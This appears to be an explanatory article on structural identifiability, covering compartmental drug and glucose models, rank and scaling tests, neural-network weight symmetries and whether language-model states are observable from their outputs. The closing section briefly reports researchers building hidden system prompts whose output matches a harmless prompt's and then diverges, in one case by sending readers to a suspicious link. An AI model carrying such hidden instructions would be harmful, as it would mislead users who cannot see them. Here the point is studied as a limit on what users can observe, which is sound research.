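# Structural identifiability and what observations can reveal about an AI system's internal states

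## Observations, hidden states and what it means to identify them

A quantity inside a system is identifiable if perfect observations of the system would leave only one possible value for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish two problems that people often confuse. Estimates are uncertain because samples are finite and vary by chance, but some questions would remain open even with an infinite sample. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from statistical inference, which concerns how to learn it.

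Biologists check for identifiability before they fit models of drugs, cells or epidemics, because they can measure only some of what their models contain. The same check applies to AI systems. Researchers say that a language model has a certain goal, holds a certain belief or solves a problem by a certain method, but they infer these things from other evidence rather than observing them directly. The inference can fail because there is too little data or because no amount of data would settle the question.

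### Weights, activations and outputs

Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ from one input to the next. A language model's output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text.

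Developers design the training process, and that process produces the AI system. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the result as a set of learned numbers that implements an algorithm, a series of steps from input to output. In almost all cases, they write, the developers do not understand this algorithm.

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, a and b. It multiplies an input x by a to get the activation h = a·x, then multiplies h by b to get the output y = b·h = a·b·x. Real networks have billions of weights and are more complicated in form, but this one is enough to show how an inference about a network's internals can go wrong.

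### What people try to infer, and from what

A belief is a temporary state. A model may treat its user as a doctor in one conversation and as a child in the next. The weights are the same in both, so the difference must lie in the activations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that people don't observe directly but assume helps produce what they do observe. If a language model acts as though it held a belief, a single number for that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many separate questions reasonably accurately. Engineers use the word observability for the property that a changing state like this can be worked out from the system's inputs and outputs.

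A claim that a model has some goal is a claim about what it would pursue across many conversations, including ones that have not happened yet. The algorithm a model runs is a separate thing to identify. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps, so observing every output would not show which one is running. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem even in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

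Whether language models have beliefs and goals is disputed. Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Others also require something to be true of the system's mechanism. This disagreement affects what there is to identify.

Evidence for any of these claims comes from behaviour, activations, or the effects of interventions. Behaviour means inputs and outputs alone. It is easy to collect and is often the only evidence available to an outsider. But beliefs and goals produce behaviour together, so different combinations can lead to the same action. Someone who opens the left of two doors may want the prize and think it is on the left, or may want to avoid the prize and think it is on the right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes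 beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, and an observer of behaviour sees only the actions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how the other two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose researchers label prompts by whether a model refuses them, and find that the activations at one layer (one stage of the computation) predict the refusals. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusals. To distinguish these cases, the researchers can intervene by overwriting the activations with chosen values, leaving the rest of the computation alone, and checking whether refusals change. If they do, then intervening at that layer changes refusal under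 the conditions tested, but the layer need not be *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may have the same effect.

Questions about single cases are more demanding. For example, a user may have bypassed the model's refusal on one prompt, and someone wants to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues class this question as counterfactual, and an average effect over many prompts does not answer it.

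### The definition

Take a class of hypotheses about a system. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution over observations, that is, how often each possible observation would turn up if the hypothesis were true. The hypotheses are identifiable if the map from hypotheses to distributions is one-to-one. In the notation of Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, θ stands for a hypothesis, usually a list of parameter values, and P_θ for the distribution it implies. Identifiability then requires that

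P_θ₁ ≠ P_θ₂ whenever θ₁ ≠ θ₂.

Even unlimited data would reveal only the distribution of the observations. Two hypotheses that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent. All the hypotheses equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class, and unlimited data can at best narrow the hypotheses down to one such class.

Researchers often need only part of a hypothesis. An economist who fits a line to data, for example, may care about its slope but not about the size of the noise around it. Basse and Bojinov therefore define identifiability with three parts: a set of hypotheses, a map from each hypothesis to what an observer would know if it were true, and a map from each hypothesis to the quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable if any two hypotheses that would leave the observer with the same knowledge also give the quantity the same value. It can therefore be identifiable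 even when the whole hypothesis is not.

For an interpretationist, there may be nothing to identify beyond the equivalence class. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* allows that several slightly different beliefs could predict the same behaviour wherever it matters, and that perhaps no further fact settles which of them the system holds. The opposing view uses the same mathematics but holds that one member of the class is true and the evidence cannot determine which.

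### When more data cannot help

An observer of the earlier network y = a·b·x can choose any input and read the output exactly. An input of 1 gives 6 and an input of 10 gives 60, so the observer learns that a·b = 6. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly, but so do a = 1 and b = 6, or a = 0.5 and b = 12. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves every output unchanged. The equivalence class is therefore the whole curve a·b = 6, and measurements after the first do not narrow it.

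This is a failure of structural identifiability. A quantity is structurally identifiable within a stated class of models if unlimited, noise-free observations of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a quantity decays at the rate p·q and again only the product is identifiable. Such a product is called an identifiable combination, which is a function that the observations determine even though the quantities it combines are unidentifiable.

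The product can be useful even without the separate parameters. In *On the importance of structural identifiability for machine learning*, Norden, Oostwal and colleagues (2025) fitted models of this sort to time series and trained classifiers on the fitted values. Classifiers trained on the identifiable combinations generalised better than those trained on the separate parameters, especially when there were few training examples. The separate parameters differed in ways that had no effect on the data, and the classifiers trained on them had learned from those differences.

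The product a·b is also enough to predict a network's output, as long as the network isn't altered. If we add 1 to the second weight, the network with a = 2 and b = 3 returns 8 for an input of 1, while the one with a = 1 and b = 6 returns 7, even though no observation before the change could have told them apart.

A quantity is practically identifiable if the available data, which are finite and noisy, determine it to a useful precision. Preston and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with the function f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Every positive θ gives a different value, so θ is structurally identifiable. But θ = 100 gives 1.01 and θ = 200 gives 1.005, and a single measurement with a typical error of 0.01 cannot distinguish them. Averaging a hundred independent measurements reduces the typical error to about 0.001, which is small enough to distinguish them, and a better instrument could do the same.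 *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* points out that a structural analysis gives a yes-or-no answer, while a practical one gives a number, typically a confidence interval.

In AI research it is easy to mistake a practical failure of identification for a structural one, or the reverse. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' raw weights could not learn to tell which task a network had been trained on. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The classifiers' failure is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. The failure is structural if the weights contain no trace of the task,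 but practical if they contain a trace that these classifiers could not find with a thousand examples.

### Degrees of identifiability

So far a quantity has been identifiable or not. There are useful cases in between.

A quantity is globally identifiable if no other value anywhere in the class fits the same observations, and locally identifiable if no other nearby value does, even if a distant one might. Preston and colleagues give the example of a curve that is the sum of two decays, e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t). If the true rates are 1 and 3, then 3 and 1 produce the same curve and no other pair does, so the rates are locally but not globally identifiable. If the observations only establish that a·b = 6, then a and b are not even locally identifiable, since a = 2.001 fits as well as a = 2 once b shrinks slightly to match. Whether a swap matters depends on what the labels mean. It would matter to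 a doctor if θ₁ described the liver and θ₂ the kidneys.

A quantity is partially identified when the data narrow it to a set or an interval of possible values. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the many meanings of "identification" in economics, gives an example from household budgets. Suppose perfect data show the average share of spending that goes on food, but not the share that goes on clothing. Shares cannot be negative and must add up to one, so if food takes 30 per cent, clothing takes between zero and 70 per cent. More data on food cannot narrow that range. In the two-weight network, if we knew from another source that a lies between 1 and 2, b would lie between 3 and 6.

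A quantity can also be identifiable up to a transformation, which means that the observations determine it except for a stated change such as reordering or rescaling. Lewbel considers an outcome that depends on a weighted sum of several factors through some unknown increasing function. Doubling all the weights and adjusting the function to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so the observations determine the ratios between the weights but not their overall size. A researcher who wants only the predictions can set the size by convention, but one studying what people would pay for a product cannot, because the weighted sum is then an amount in dollars. The same problem arises for claims about goals, since a person's choices may reveal how they rank the options without revealing how much more they value the first than the second.

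### Identifiable from what, and within which class

Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. An observer will never tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can do so at once with a magnet. Whether the same two filings can be distinguished therefore depends on the kind of observation.

The two-weight network behaves in the same way. An observer who can read the activation h as well as the output can calculate a as h/x and b as y/h, which removes the ambiguity. Some interventions also help. Setting h to 1 and reading the output gives b directly, but doubling h gives no information about either weight because it doubles the output whatever a and b are.

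Identifiability depends just as much on the class of hypotheses. Suppose the observer sees only outputs but assumes that a and b are prime numbers, with a no larger than b. A product of 6 then leaves only a = 2 and b = 3, and every other product that can occur also has a single solution. If the observer instead assumes that a and b are whole numbers above 1, with a smaller than b, 6 still has one solution but 12 has two, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. Basse and Bojinov therefore distinguish between identifiability at a particular observation and identifiability everywhere.

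An assumption of this kind singles out one answer when the data alone cannot, and the data cannot test the assumption. If the true weights are 1 and 6, an observer who assumed primes gets a unique answer that fits the data perfectly but is wrong. Lewbel argues that identification requires a model even in purely experimental settings, counting as part of the "model" every assumption about how the data were generated and collected.

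"The goal is identifiable" is therefore an incomplete statement without a specified class of models and kind of observation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) specify both in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent's behaviour is guided by a world model, an internal picture of how its surroundings work, and they take behaviour as the only evidence. From these assumptions, they derive bounds on how the agent will act in environments where nobody has yet observed it.

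## How biologists test whether a model's hidden quantities can be recovered

Biologists usually write their models as differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. The equations define the class of models, and the experimenter's plan for what to administer and measure defines the kind of observation. Given both, a modeller can test identifiability mathematically before collecting any data.

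Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, asked how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings. They gave particular attention to compartmental models, in which a substance moves between a few well-mixed pools. Jacquez and Greif (1985), in *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability*, credit Bellman and Åström with introducing the term "structural identifiability".

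### A drug in two compartments

Consider a drug that enters the blood (compartment 1) at a known rate u and passes back and forth between the blood and a tissue (compartment 2). The amounts in the two compartments are x₁ and x₂, and the experimenter measures only x₁. Four unknown rates govern the movement. Each hour a fraction k₂₁ of the drug in the blood moves to the tissue and a fraction k₁₂ of the drug in the tissue moves back, while k₀₁ and k₀₂ are the rates of elimination from the blood and the tissue:

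dx₁/dt = −(k₂₁ + k₀₁)·x₁ + k₁₂·x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = k₂₁·x₁ − (k₁₂ + k₀₂)·x₂

The Laplace transform turns these into ordinary algebra. If both compartments start empty, it replaces each function of time with a function of a new variable s (written here with a capital letter), and each time derivative becomes a multiplication by s. It helps to abbreviate the total exit rates as E₁ = k₂₁ + k₀₁ and E₂ = k₁₂ + k₀₂, and the product k₁₂·k₂₁ as R. The second equation then gives X₂ = k₂₁·X₁/(s + E₂). Substituting this into the first gives the transfer function, the ratio of output to input:

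X₁/U = (s + E₂) / ((s + E₁)(s + E₂) − R)

Perfect measurements determine every coefficient of this function. The numerator gives E₂. The denominator expands to s² + (E₁ + E₂)s + (E₁E₂ − R), so once E₂ is known, the middle coefficient gives E₁ and the last then gives R. The rates enter the function only through these three quantities, so the data determine three identifiable combinations, k₁₂ + k₀₂, k₂₁ + k₀₁ and k₁₂·k₂₁, but there are four rates to find. Meshkat, Kuo and DiStefano (2014), in *On Finding and Using Identifiable Parameter Combinations*, find the same three combinations for a version of the model that biologists have used to follow labelled cholesterol through the human body. In that version the volume of compartment 1 is also unknown, but the data determine it.

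The models in this table all have E₁ = 3, E₂ = 4 and R = 6.

| | k₂₁ | k₀₁ | k₁₂ | k₀₂ | Share of the dose eliminated from the blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | two thirds |
| Model B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Model C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | all |

The models have the same transfer function, (s + 4)/((s + 1)(s + 6)), so they are observationally equivalent. After a one-unit injection, each predicts 0.6e^(−t) + 0.4e^(−6t) units in the blood t hours later, and their predictions also match exactly for any other dosing schedule.

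Models A and B still disagree on whether the blood eliminates any drug. After the same injection, the tissue contains k₂₁·(e^(−t) − e^(−6t))/5 units, so at every moment Model B has 1.5 times as much drug there as Model A. If the patient's kidneys failed and elimination from the blood stopped, the total exposure (the area under the blood curve) would triple in Model A and stay the same in Model B.

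The data still rule out some values, because a rate cannot be negative. Since k₀₁ = 3 − k₂₁, k₂₁ can be at most 3, and since k₀₂ = 4 − 6/k₂₁, k₂₁ must be at least 1.5. So k₂₁ is partially identified as lying between 1.5 and 3, a case Meshkat and colleagues call "interval identifiable". The interval does little to show where the drug leaves the body, because Models B and C are at its opposite ends.

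### What it takes to recover the rates

The easiest fix is to assume that one of the rates is zero. If the drug leaves only from the blood, then k₀₂ = 0, which gives k₁₂ = 4 and k₂₁ = k₀₁ = 1.5. This is Model C, now the only solution. Meshkat and colleagues note that drug studies make this assumption more often than the alternative, k₀₁ = 0, which also gives a single solution, Model B. But the assumption may be false, and an analyst cannot tell from the data. If Model A is true, assuming k₀₂ = 0 makes the estimate of k₂₁ 25% too low and that of k₀₁ 50% too high.

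A second solution is to measure x₂ as well. The transfer function from the input to x₂ is k₂₁/((s + 1)(s + 6)), so its numerator gives k₂₁ directly, and the other three rates can then be calculated. Jacquez and Greif compared these experiments on the same model and found that measuring compartment 1 alone identified none of the rates, measuring compartment 2 alone identified only k₂₁, and measuring both identified all four.

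This requires a tissue sample, which is harder to get than a blood sample. The measurement must also give an amount rather than a concentration. A concentration is x₂ divided by the volume of the tissue compartment, so if that volume is unknown, only the ratio of k₂₁ to the volume is identifiable and the ambiguity returns. However, one perfect measurement of x₂ would be enough in this model, without a whole second curve, because x₂ is k₂₁ times a curve that the blood data already determine. Alsammani describes theorems of this kind for several epidemic models, where the number of single measurements needed depends on the model.

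Knowing the starting state can also help. The blood data determine the product k₁₂·x₂(0), so k₁₂ can be calculated if x₂(0), the starting amount in the tissue, is known and is not zero. Before a first dose, it is zero. *A simple method for identifying parameter correlations* emphasises this effect of starting conditions for the same two-compartment model.

A modeller who needs only the blood curve can leave the ambiguity alone and rewrite the model without it. Replacing x₂ with z = k₁₂·x₂ gives

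dx₁/dt = −E₁·x₁ + z + u

dz/dt = R·x₁ − E₂·z

Every coefficient is now identifiable, but none of them is an elimination rate, so the rewritten model no longer describes where the drug leaves the body.

### Input-output equations

Transfer functions work only for linear models, and most models in biology are nonlinear. A more general approach, based on differential algebra, removes the hidden variables by repeated differentiation and substitution until only inputs, outputs and their derivatives remain.

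For the drug model, the first equation gives k₁₂·x₂ = y′ + E₁·y − u, where y is the measured x₁ and a prime marks a time derivative. Differentiating this, and using the second equation to replace the derivative of x₂, produces

y″ + (E₁ + E₂)·y′ + (E₁E₂ − R)·y = u′ + E₂·u

which has the same coefficients as the transfer function.

The same steps work on a simple nonlinear model of blood glucose. Glucose G enters the blood at a known rate u. The body removes it at a rate c + s_i·I per unit of glucose, where I is the amount of insulin and s_i is the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The pancreas secretes insulin at the rate p·G, and the body clears it at the rate d·I:

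dG/dt = u − (c + s_i·I)·G

dI/dt = p·G − d·I

A doctor measures only glucose. The quantity z = (u − G′)/G is computable from the measurements, and by the first equation it equals c + s_i·I. Differentiating z and substituting the second equation gives

z′ = (p·s_i)·G − d·z + c·d

The data can therefore determine d, c and the product p·s_i, but not p and s_i separately. A patient who secretes half as much insulin as another but is twice as sensitive to it has exactly the same glucose curve, so glucose measurements alone cannot distinguish weak secretion from poor sensitivity. Measuring insulin as well would distinguish them.

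In larger models it can be hard to see whether the coefficients determine the parameters. Programs such as COMBOS, which Meshkat and colleagues built, check this using Gröbner bases, a standard technique for simplifying systems of polynomial equations. When the parameters themselves are unidentifiable, these programs list the combinations of parameters that are identifiable.

The method assumes that a single experiment determines every coefficient. This is nearly always true but can fail, and some software does not account for the exceptions. Alsammani gives a counterexample in which a hidden state x never changes and the two outputs are x and θ·x + θ². If x is 1 and the second output is 6, θ may be 2 or −3. The program DAISY still classifies θ as globally identifiable, because θ is itself a coefficient of an input-output equation. A second experiment with x = 2 would distinguish the two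 candidates, since the second output would be 8 if θ is 2 and 3 if θ is −3.

### The rank test

Another method comes from control engineering, where a test for observability checks whether a system's outputs reveal its internal states. A parameter can be treated as a state that never changes, so the same test can check states and parameters together. In *Structural Identifiability of Dynamic Systems Biology Models*, Villaverde, Barreiro and Papachristodoulou (2016) developed a version for large nonlinear models.

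A small example shows the steps. Take a measured quantity x that decays at the rate a·b, with a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1 at the moment of interest. The output and its first two time derivatives are x, −a·b·x and a²b²·x. The next step is to work out how strongly each of these three responds to a small change in x, in a and in b:

| | x | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| first derivative | −6 | −3 | −2 |
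| second derivative | 36 | 36 | 24 |

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent columns. Here the column for a is 1.5 times the column for b, so the rank is 2, although there are three unknowns. A small change in a therefore has the same effect as a change 1.5 times as large in b. Taking further derivatives would give the same ratio.

The analyst finds which unknowns are unidentifiable by deleting one column at a time and checking whether the rank falls. Deleting the column for a leaves the rank at 2, so a is unidentifiable, and the same holds for b. Deleting the column for x lowers the rank to 1, so x is identifiable. The two-compartment drug model has six unknowns (four rates and two amounts), and the rank is 5. Only deleting the column for x₁ lowers it, so x₁ is the only identifiable unknown.

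Derivatives of an order equal to or above the number of unknowns cannot raise the rank, which limits how many are needed. The expressions can become enormous well before that limit. Villaverde and colleagues suggest replacing the symbols with prime numbers before computing the rank, which makes accidental cancellation unlikely.

The rank test covers only small changes, so it establishes local identifiability and can miss a distant second solution. Alsammani gives a drug model in which no drug leaves the body directly from the tissue and the experimenter measures the tissue instead of the blood. This model passes the rank test, even though the data determine only k₂₁ and the sum and product of k₀₁ and k₁₂. If the true values of k₀₁ and k₁₂ are 1 and 2, then 2 and 1 fit equally well. In a simulation, the tissue curves for the two pairs differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

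Repeating that experiment does not show which value belongs to which rate, but changing it can. Suppose an inhibitor lowers the elimination rate k₀₁ and leaves the other rates alone. The original data give the pair 1 and 2, and the new data might give 0.5 and 2. The value common to both pairs, 2, must be k₁₂.

### Searching for symmetries

Each failure so far comes from a symmetry, a change to the hidden quantities that leaves every measurement unchanged. Finding one proves that a model is unidentifiable and shows which quantities can compensate for each other. *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* (Castro and de Boer, 2020) describes a search for symmetries that a biologist can often do by hand. The biologist multiplies every parameter and every unmeasured variable by its own unknown factor, requires each independent term of the equations to keep its value, and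 solves for the factors. A parameter is identifiable only if its factor has to be 1.

In the glucose model, the factor for c must be 1 because G is measured and c appears in the term c·G. In the term s_i·I·G, the factors for s_i and I must multiply to 1. In the insulin equation, secretion must scale by the same factor as insulin, so p and I have the same factor, and the clearance rate d has the factor 1. The factors for p and s_i therefore multiply to 1 but are otherwise free, so again only the product p·s_i is identifiable.

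The drug model needs more care because k₂₁·x₁ and k₀₁·x₁ are not independent terms. Only their sum has to stay the same, so one rate can grow while the other shrinks. A search that allows for this finds that, for any suitable factor λ, the blood curve is unchanged when k₂₁ and x₂ are multiplied by λ, k₁₂ is divided by λ, and the two elimination rates change to compensate. Setting λ = 1.5 turns Model A into Model B.

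Failing to find a symmetry proves less than finding one, because the method detects only continuous rescalings. As Castro and de Boer acknowledge, it misses discrete symmetries such as the exchange of two rates.

### Inputs that vary enough

Some parameters are identifiable only if the experimenter disturbs the system in the right way. Suppose a doctor holds a patient's glucose steady at one level after another and records the infusion that each level requires. In the glucose model every steady level satisfies

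u/G = c + (p·s_i/d)·G

so any number of steady levels reveals only the intercept and slope of a straight line. The clearance rate d remains mixed up with p·s_i until glucose changes over time. No infusion schedule, however elaborate, can separate p from s_i, because the symmetry between them holds for every input.

The rank test can show what kind of input is needed. In *Full observability and estimation of unknown inputs, states and parameters*, Villaverde, Tsiantis and Banga (2019) set time derivatives of the input to zero in the matrix and compute the rank again. Setting all of them to zero represents a constant input, while leaving only the first one free represents a steady ramp. Some models that are unidentifiable under a constant input become identifiable under a ramp. They also warn that a model with structural faults may give wrong values for its unmeasured states, which in medicine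 could lead to a wrong diagnosis or poorer treatment.

When the drug model has no elimination from the tissue, an experimenter who supplies a known, varied infusion can identify all three rates by measuring the blood. Alsammani finds that the same measurements identify none of them if there is no infusion and the starting amounts are unknown.

### From perfect data to real data

A structurally identifiable parameter may still be impossible to estimate from the available data. Biologists commonly check for this with the profile likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data under those values. The analyst fixes one parameter at a chosen value, adjusts all the others to get the best possible fit, and records the resulting likelihood. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve called the profile. The values at which the logarithm of the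 likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval.

For the drug model with only blood measurements, the profile for k₂₁ is flat from 1.5 to 3, even with more blood samples, because changes in the other rates can always offset changes in k₂₁ within that range.

The profile looks different when the problem is practical. Suppose the doctor takes the first blood sample an hour after the injection. By then the slow term of the blood curve, 0.6e^(−t), is about 0.22, while the fast term, 0.4e^(−6t), is about 0.001, too small to detect in any realistic noise. A fast rate of 6, 10 or 100 per hour fits almost equally well, but low values fit badly. As the rate increases, the profile therefore climbs and then levels off, and the confidence interval has a lower limit but no upper one. Sampling earlier does help in this case, because a quarter of an hour after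 the injection the fast term still makes up 16 per cent of the total.

Parameters can be identifiable but still hard to tell apart. Jacquez and Greif simulated 50 measurements of the two-compartment model and calculated correlations showing how far a change in one rate could compensate for a change in another. With only the blood measured, every pair of rates had a correlation of 1 or −1, which indicates a structural problem. With both compartments measured, the correlations were less extreme, but one was still −0.95. An experimenter would need precise data to estimate those two rates separately.

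### How the methods perform

In *Structural Identifiability of Systems Biology Models*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2011) tried seven methods on six biological models. No method succeeded on all six. The similarity transformation, a classical method, gave no result for any model, either because its conditions did not hold or because it required too much computation.

Chis and colleagues judged the generating series method the best compromise between the range of models it can handle, the computation it needs and the detail of its answer. The method expands the output as a series in time and in the input, so that each coefficient is a function of the parameters. A table then marks which parameters appear in which coefficients. A coefficient with only one parameter can be solved for that parameter, which may leave other coefficients with only one unknown. On a model with 20 equations and 22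 parameters, this took seconds, while differential algebra took a couple of hours. On a model of NF-κB, a protein complex that regulates genes, the method showed that the unknown parameters were globally identifiable, while the differential algebra programs ran out of memory. But the series never ends, so a parameter that has not yet appeared might appear later. They therefore recommend differential algebra for establishing that a parameter is unidentifiable.

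The methods sometimes gave conflicting results. For a polynomial version of a model of oscillating enzymes, with every variable measured, the series methods classified all the parameters as globally identifiable, while DAISY classified the model as unidentifiable. The series methods used the known starting values and DAISY did not, so the results applied to different problems.

Software has improved since then, but running time is still hard to predict. Alsammani used a newer differential algebra program to analyse small models on a laptop in under 0.2 seconds. In tests by the program's developers, a four-state model took about 400 seconds, a twelve-state model took 40, and a fifteen-state model of NF-κB had not finished after five hours.

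Even standard models can have parameters that the available measurements can't determine. One of Alsammani's examples, a model of a virus infecting a patient's cells, has six parameters, and the only measurement is the amount of virus in the blood. Two parameters are globally identifiable, two are only locally identifiable and two are unidentifiable. The locally identifiable ones are the rate at which the body clears the virus and the rate at which infected cells die. The measurements yield two values but can't determine which value belongs to which rate. Counting uninfected cells as well makes the two unidentifiable parameters identifiable but leaves this ambiguity in place. Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. For HIV, earlier researchers had estimated that a free virus particle lasts about 0.3 days and an infected cell about 2.2 days, which implies that clearance is the faster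 process.

In a five-parameter epidemic model, no parameter is globally identifiable from hospital admissions alone, and only one, the rate at which exposed people become infectious, is locally identifiable. Adding the number of new infections makes four of the five locally identifiable, and fixing the incubation period from clinical data then makes the other three globally identifiable. The fifth parameter, the hospital discharge rate, affects neither kind of data, so estimating it requires a count of occupied beds.

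Alsammani simulated two epidemics of a waterborne disease such as cholera. They had different rates of recovery and of pathogen decay in the water, and Alsammani chose the strength of waterborne transmission and the starting conditions to compensate. The curves of new infections differed by less than 10⁻¹³, but the number of people infected at a given moment differed by up to 9 per cent of the population.

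## What is still hidden when every activation can be read

A researcher who has a neural network's weights can read every number the network computes. Outside users of a commercial language model usually see only text, so their position is closer to that of a doctor who has to infer from a patient's blood how much drug is in the tissue.

### Hidden states seen only through outputs

Engineers write a linear system with hidden state x, input u and output y as

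dx/dt = A·x + B·u

y = C·x

where x is a list of numbers and A, B and C are matrices (tables of fixed coefficients). Suppose the observer doesn't know these coefficients. Let T be any invertible matrix, meaning a linear mixing of the state's numbers that can be undone, and describe the system by z = T·x instead. Substituting x = T⁻¹·z gives

dz/dt = (T·A·T⁻¹)·z + (T·B)·u

y = (C·T⁻¹)·z

These equations have the same form and give the same output for every input. At best, then, the outputs identify the system up to a linear change of coordinates.

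The drug models are an example, since multiplying the tissue amount in Model A by 1.5 turns it into Model B. Other choices of T change the picture more. If we replace the tissue amount in Model A with the total amount in both compartments, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, the equations become

dx₁/dt = −6·x₁ + 3·z₂ + u

dz₂/dt = −z₂ + u

In the original equations each compartment feeds the other, but in the new ones z₂ affects x₁ while x₁ has no effect on z₂. Whether one part of a system influences another can therefore depend on the coordinates. A biologist would not accept the new version as a compartmental model, because each compartment has to be a separate physical pool and the total, z₂, includes the blood. AI researchers have no equivalent rule for the hidden state of a network.

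Some parts of a state never affect the output. Suppose a third equation tracks the drug that has collected in the patient's bladder. None of it returns to the blood, so a doctor cannot use blood measurements to work out how much was there at the start, even if she knows every rate. The rank test detects such cases. In a neural network, the equivalent is a hidden unit (one of the numbers in a layer) whose outgoing weights are all zero.

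### Different weights, same function

If the network y = a·b·x has many hidden units instead of one, a and b become matrices W₁ and W₂. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, any invertible matrix g gives another pair of weights, g·W₁ and W₂·g⁻¹, that computes the same function. This is the same change of coordinates as z = T·x, applied to the activations.

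Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, which removes much of this freedom. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. We can still reorder the units, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, and a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3·ReLU(2x) and 0.3·ReLU(20x) are the same function, but when x is 1 the unit's activation is 2 in the first version and 20 in the second. Reordering works for any nonlinear function, but *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that continuous rescaling fails for some, such as tanh. Someone who knew exactly what function a ReLU network computes still could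 not tell what its seventh unit does or how strongly it responds.

If a network has more units than it needs, its weights can also vary in other ways without changing the function it computes. Two copies of a unit can share its outgoing weight, and two copies with opposite outgoing weights cancel out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a common method of comparing networks with brains. The method measures how similar a system's internal activity is for each pair of inputs, and compares the resulting tables of similarities across systems. The paper's example is a small network that learns XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that computed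 different functions could have highly correlated ones.

One way to get a unique answer is to assume the network has the smallest weights that can compute its function. For the unit above, the incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 6, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are √6, about 2.45. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which this assumption makes the table of similarities unique. Nobody can test the assumption from outputs alone, but anyone who has the weights can check whether it holds.

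### When a language model's state is its text

In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) find that current transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are observable, meaning that their output reveals their state. This is no longer true in general if the provider adds instructions that the user cannot see (a hidden system prompt).

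The positive result depends on what "state" means. The paper's earlier version, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), defines the state as the last c tokens of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one and c is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. At each step the model adds a token and the oldest one drops out. After c steps the state contains only tokens the observer has seen the model write, so the observer knows the whole state. An observer who also wrote the prompt knows it from the start. The proof's only assumption about how the model chooses tokens is that the choice is deterministic, so the proof would also apply to a program that always writes the same word.

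The paper treats activations as a function of this state, not as part of it. An observer could calculate them from the text, but only with the weights. The meaning of "state" also varies within the field. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, uses the word for the sequence of tokens in one place and for the hidden activations in another.

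Liu and colleagues also conclude that the output determines the "meaning" of the state. They define the meaning of a text as the set of texts that give the model the same activations or, alternatively, the same probabilities for what comes next. An observer who knows the exact text already knows which set it belongs to, so this conclusion adds nothing to the previous one. Knowing the set does not reveal what the text refers to or what the model would infer from it.

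Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 different one-token hidden prompts, with the models always choosing the most probable next token. After 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts that still produced identical text contained about 35 per cent of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. As in biology, a better input helped. When the researchers optimised the user's prompt to tell the hidden ones apart, the largest group in GPT-2 fell to 1 per cent, although this prompt consisted of arbitrary numbers that no user could type. They also built hidden prompts whose output matched a harmless prompt's for a while and then diverged, in one case by sending the reader to a suspicious link. A user who has seen only the matching part cannot rule out such a prompt.

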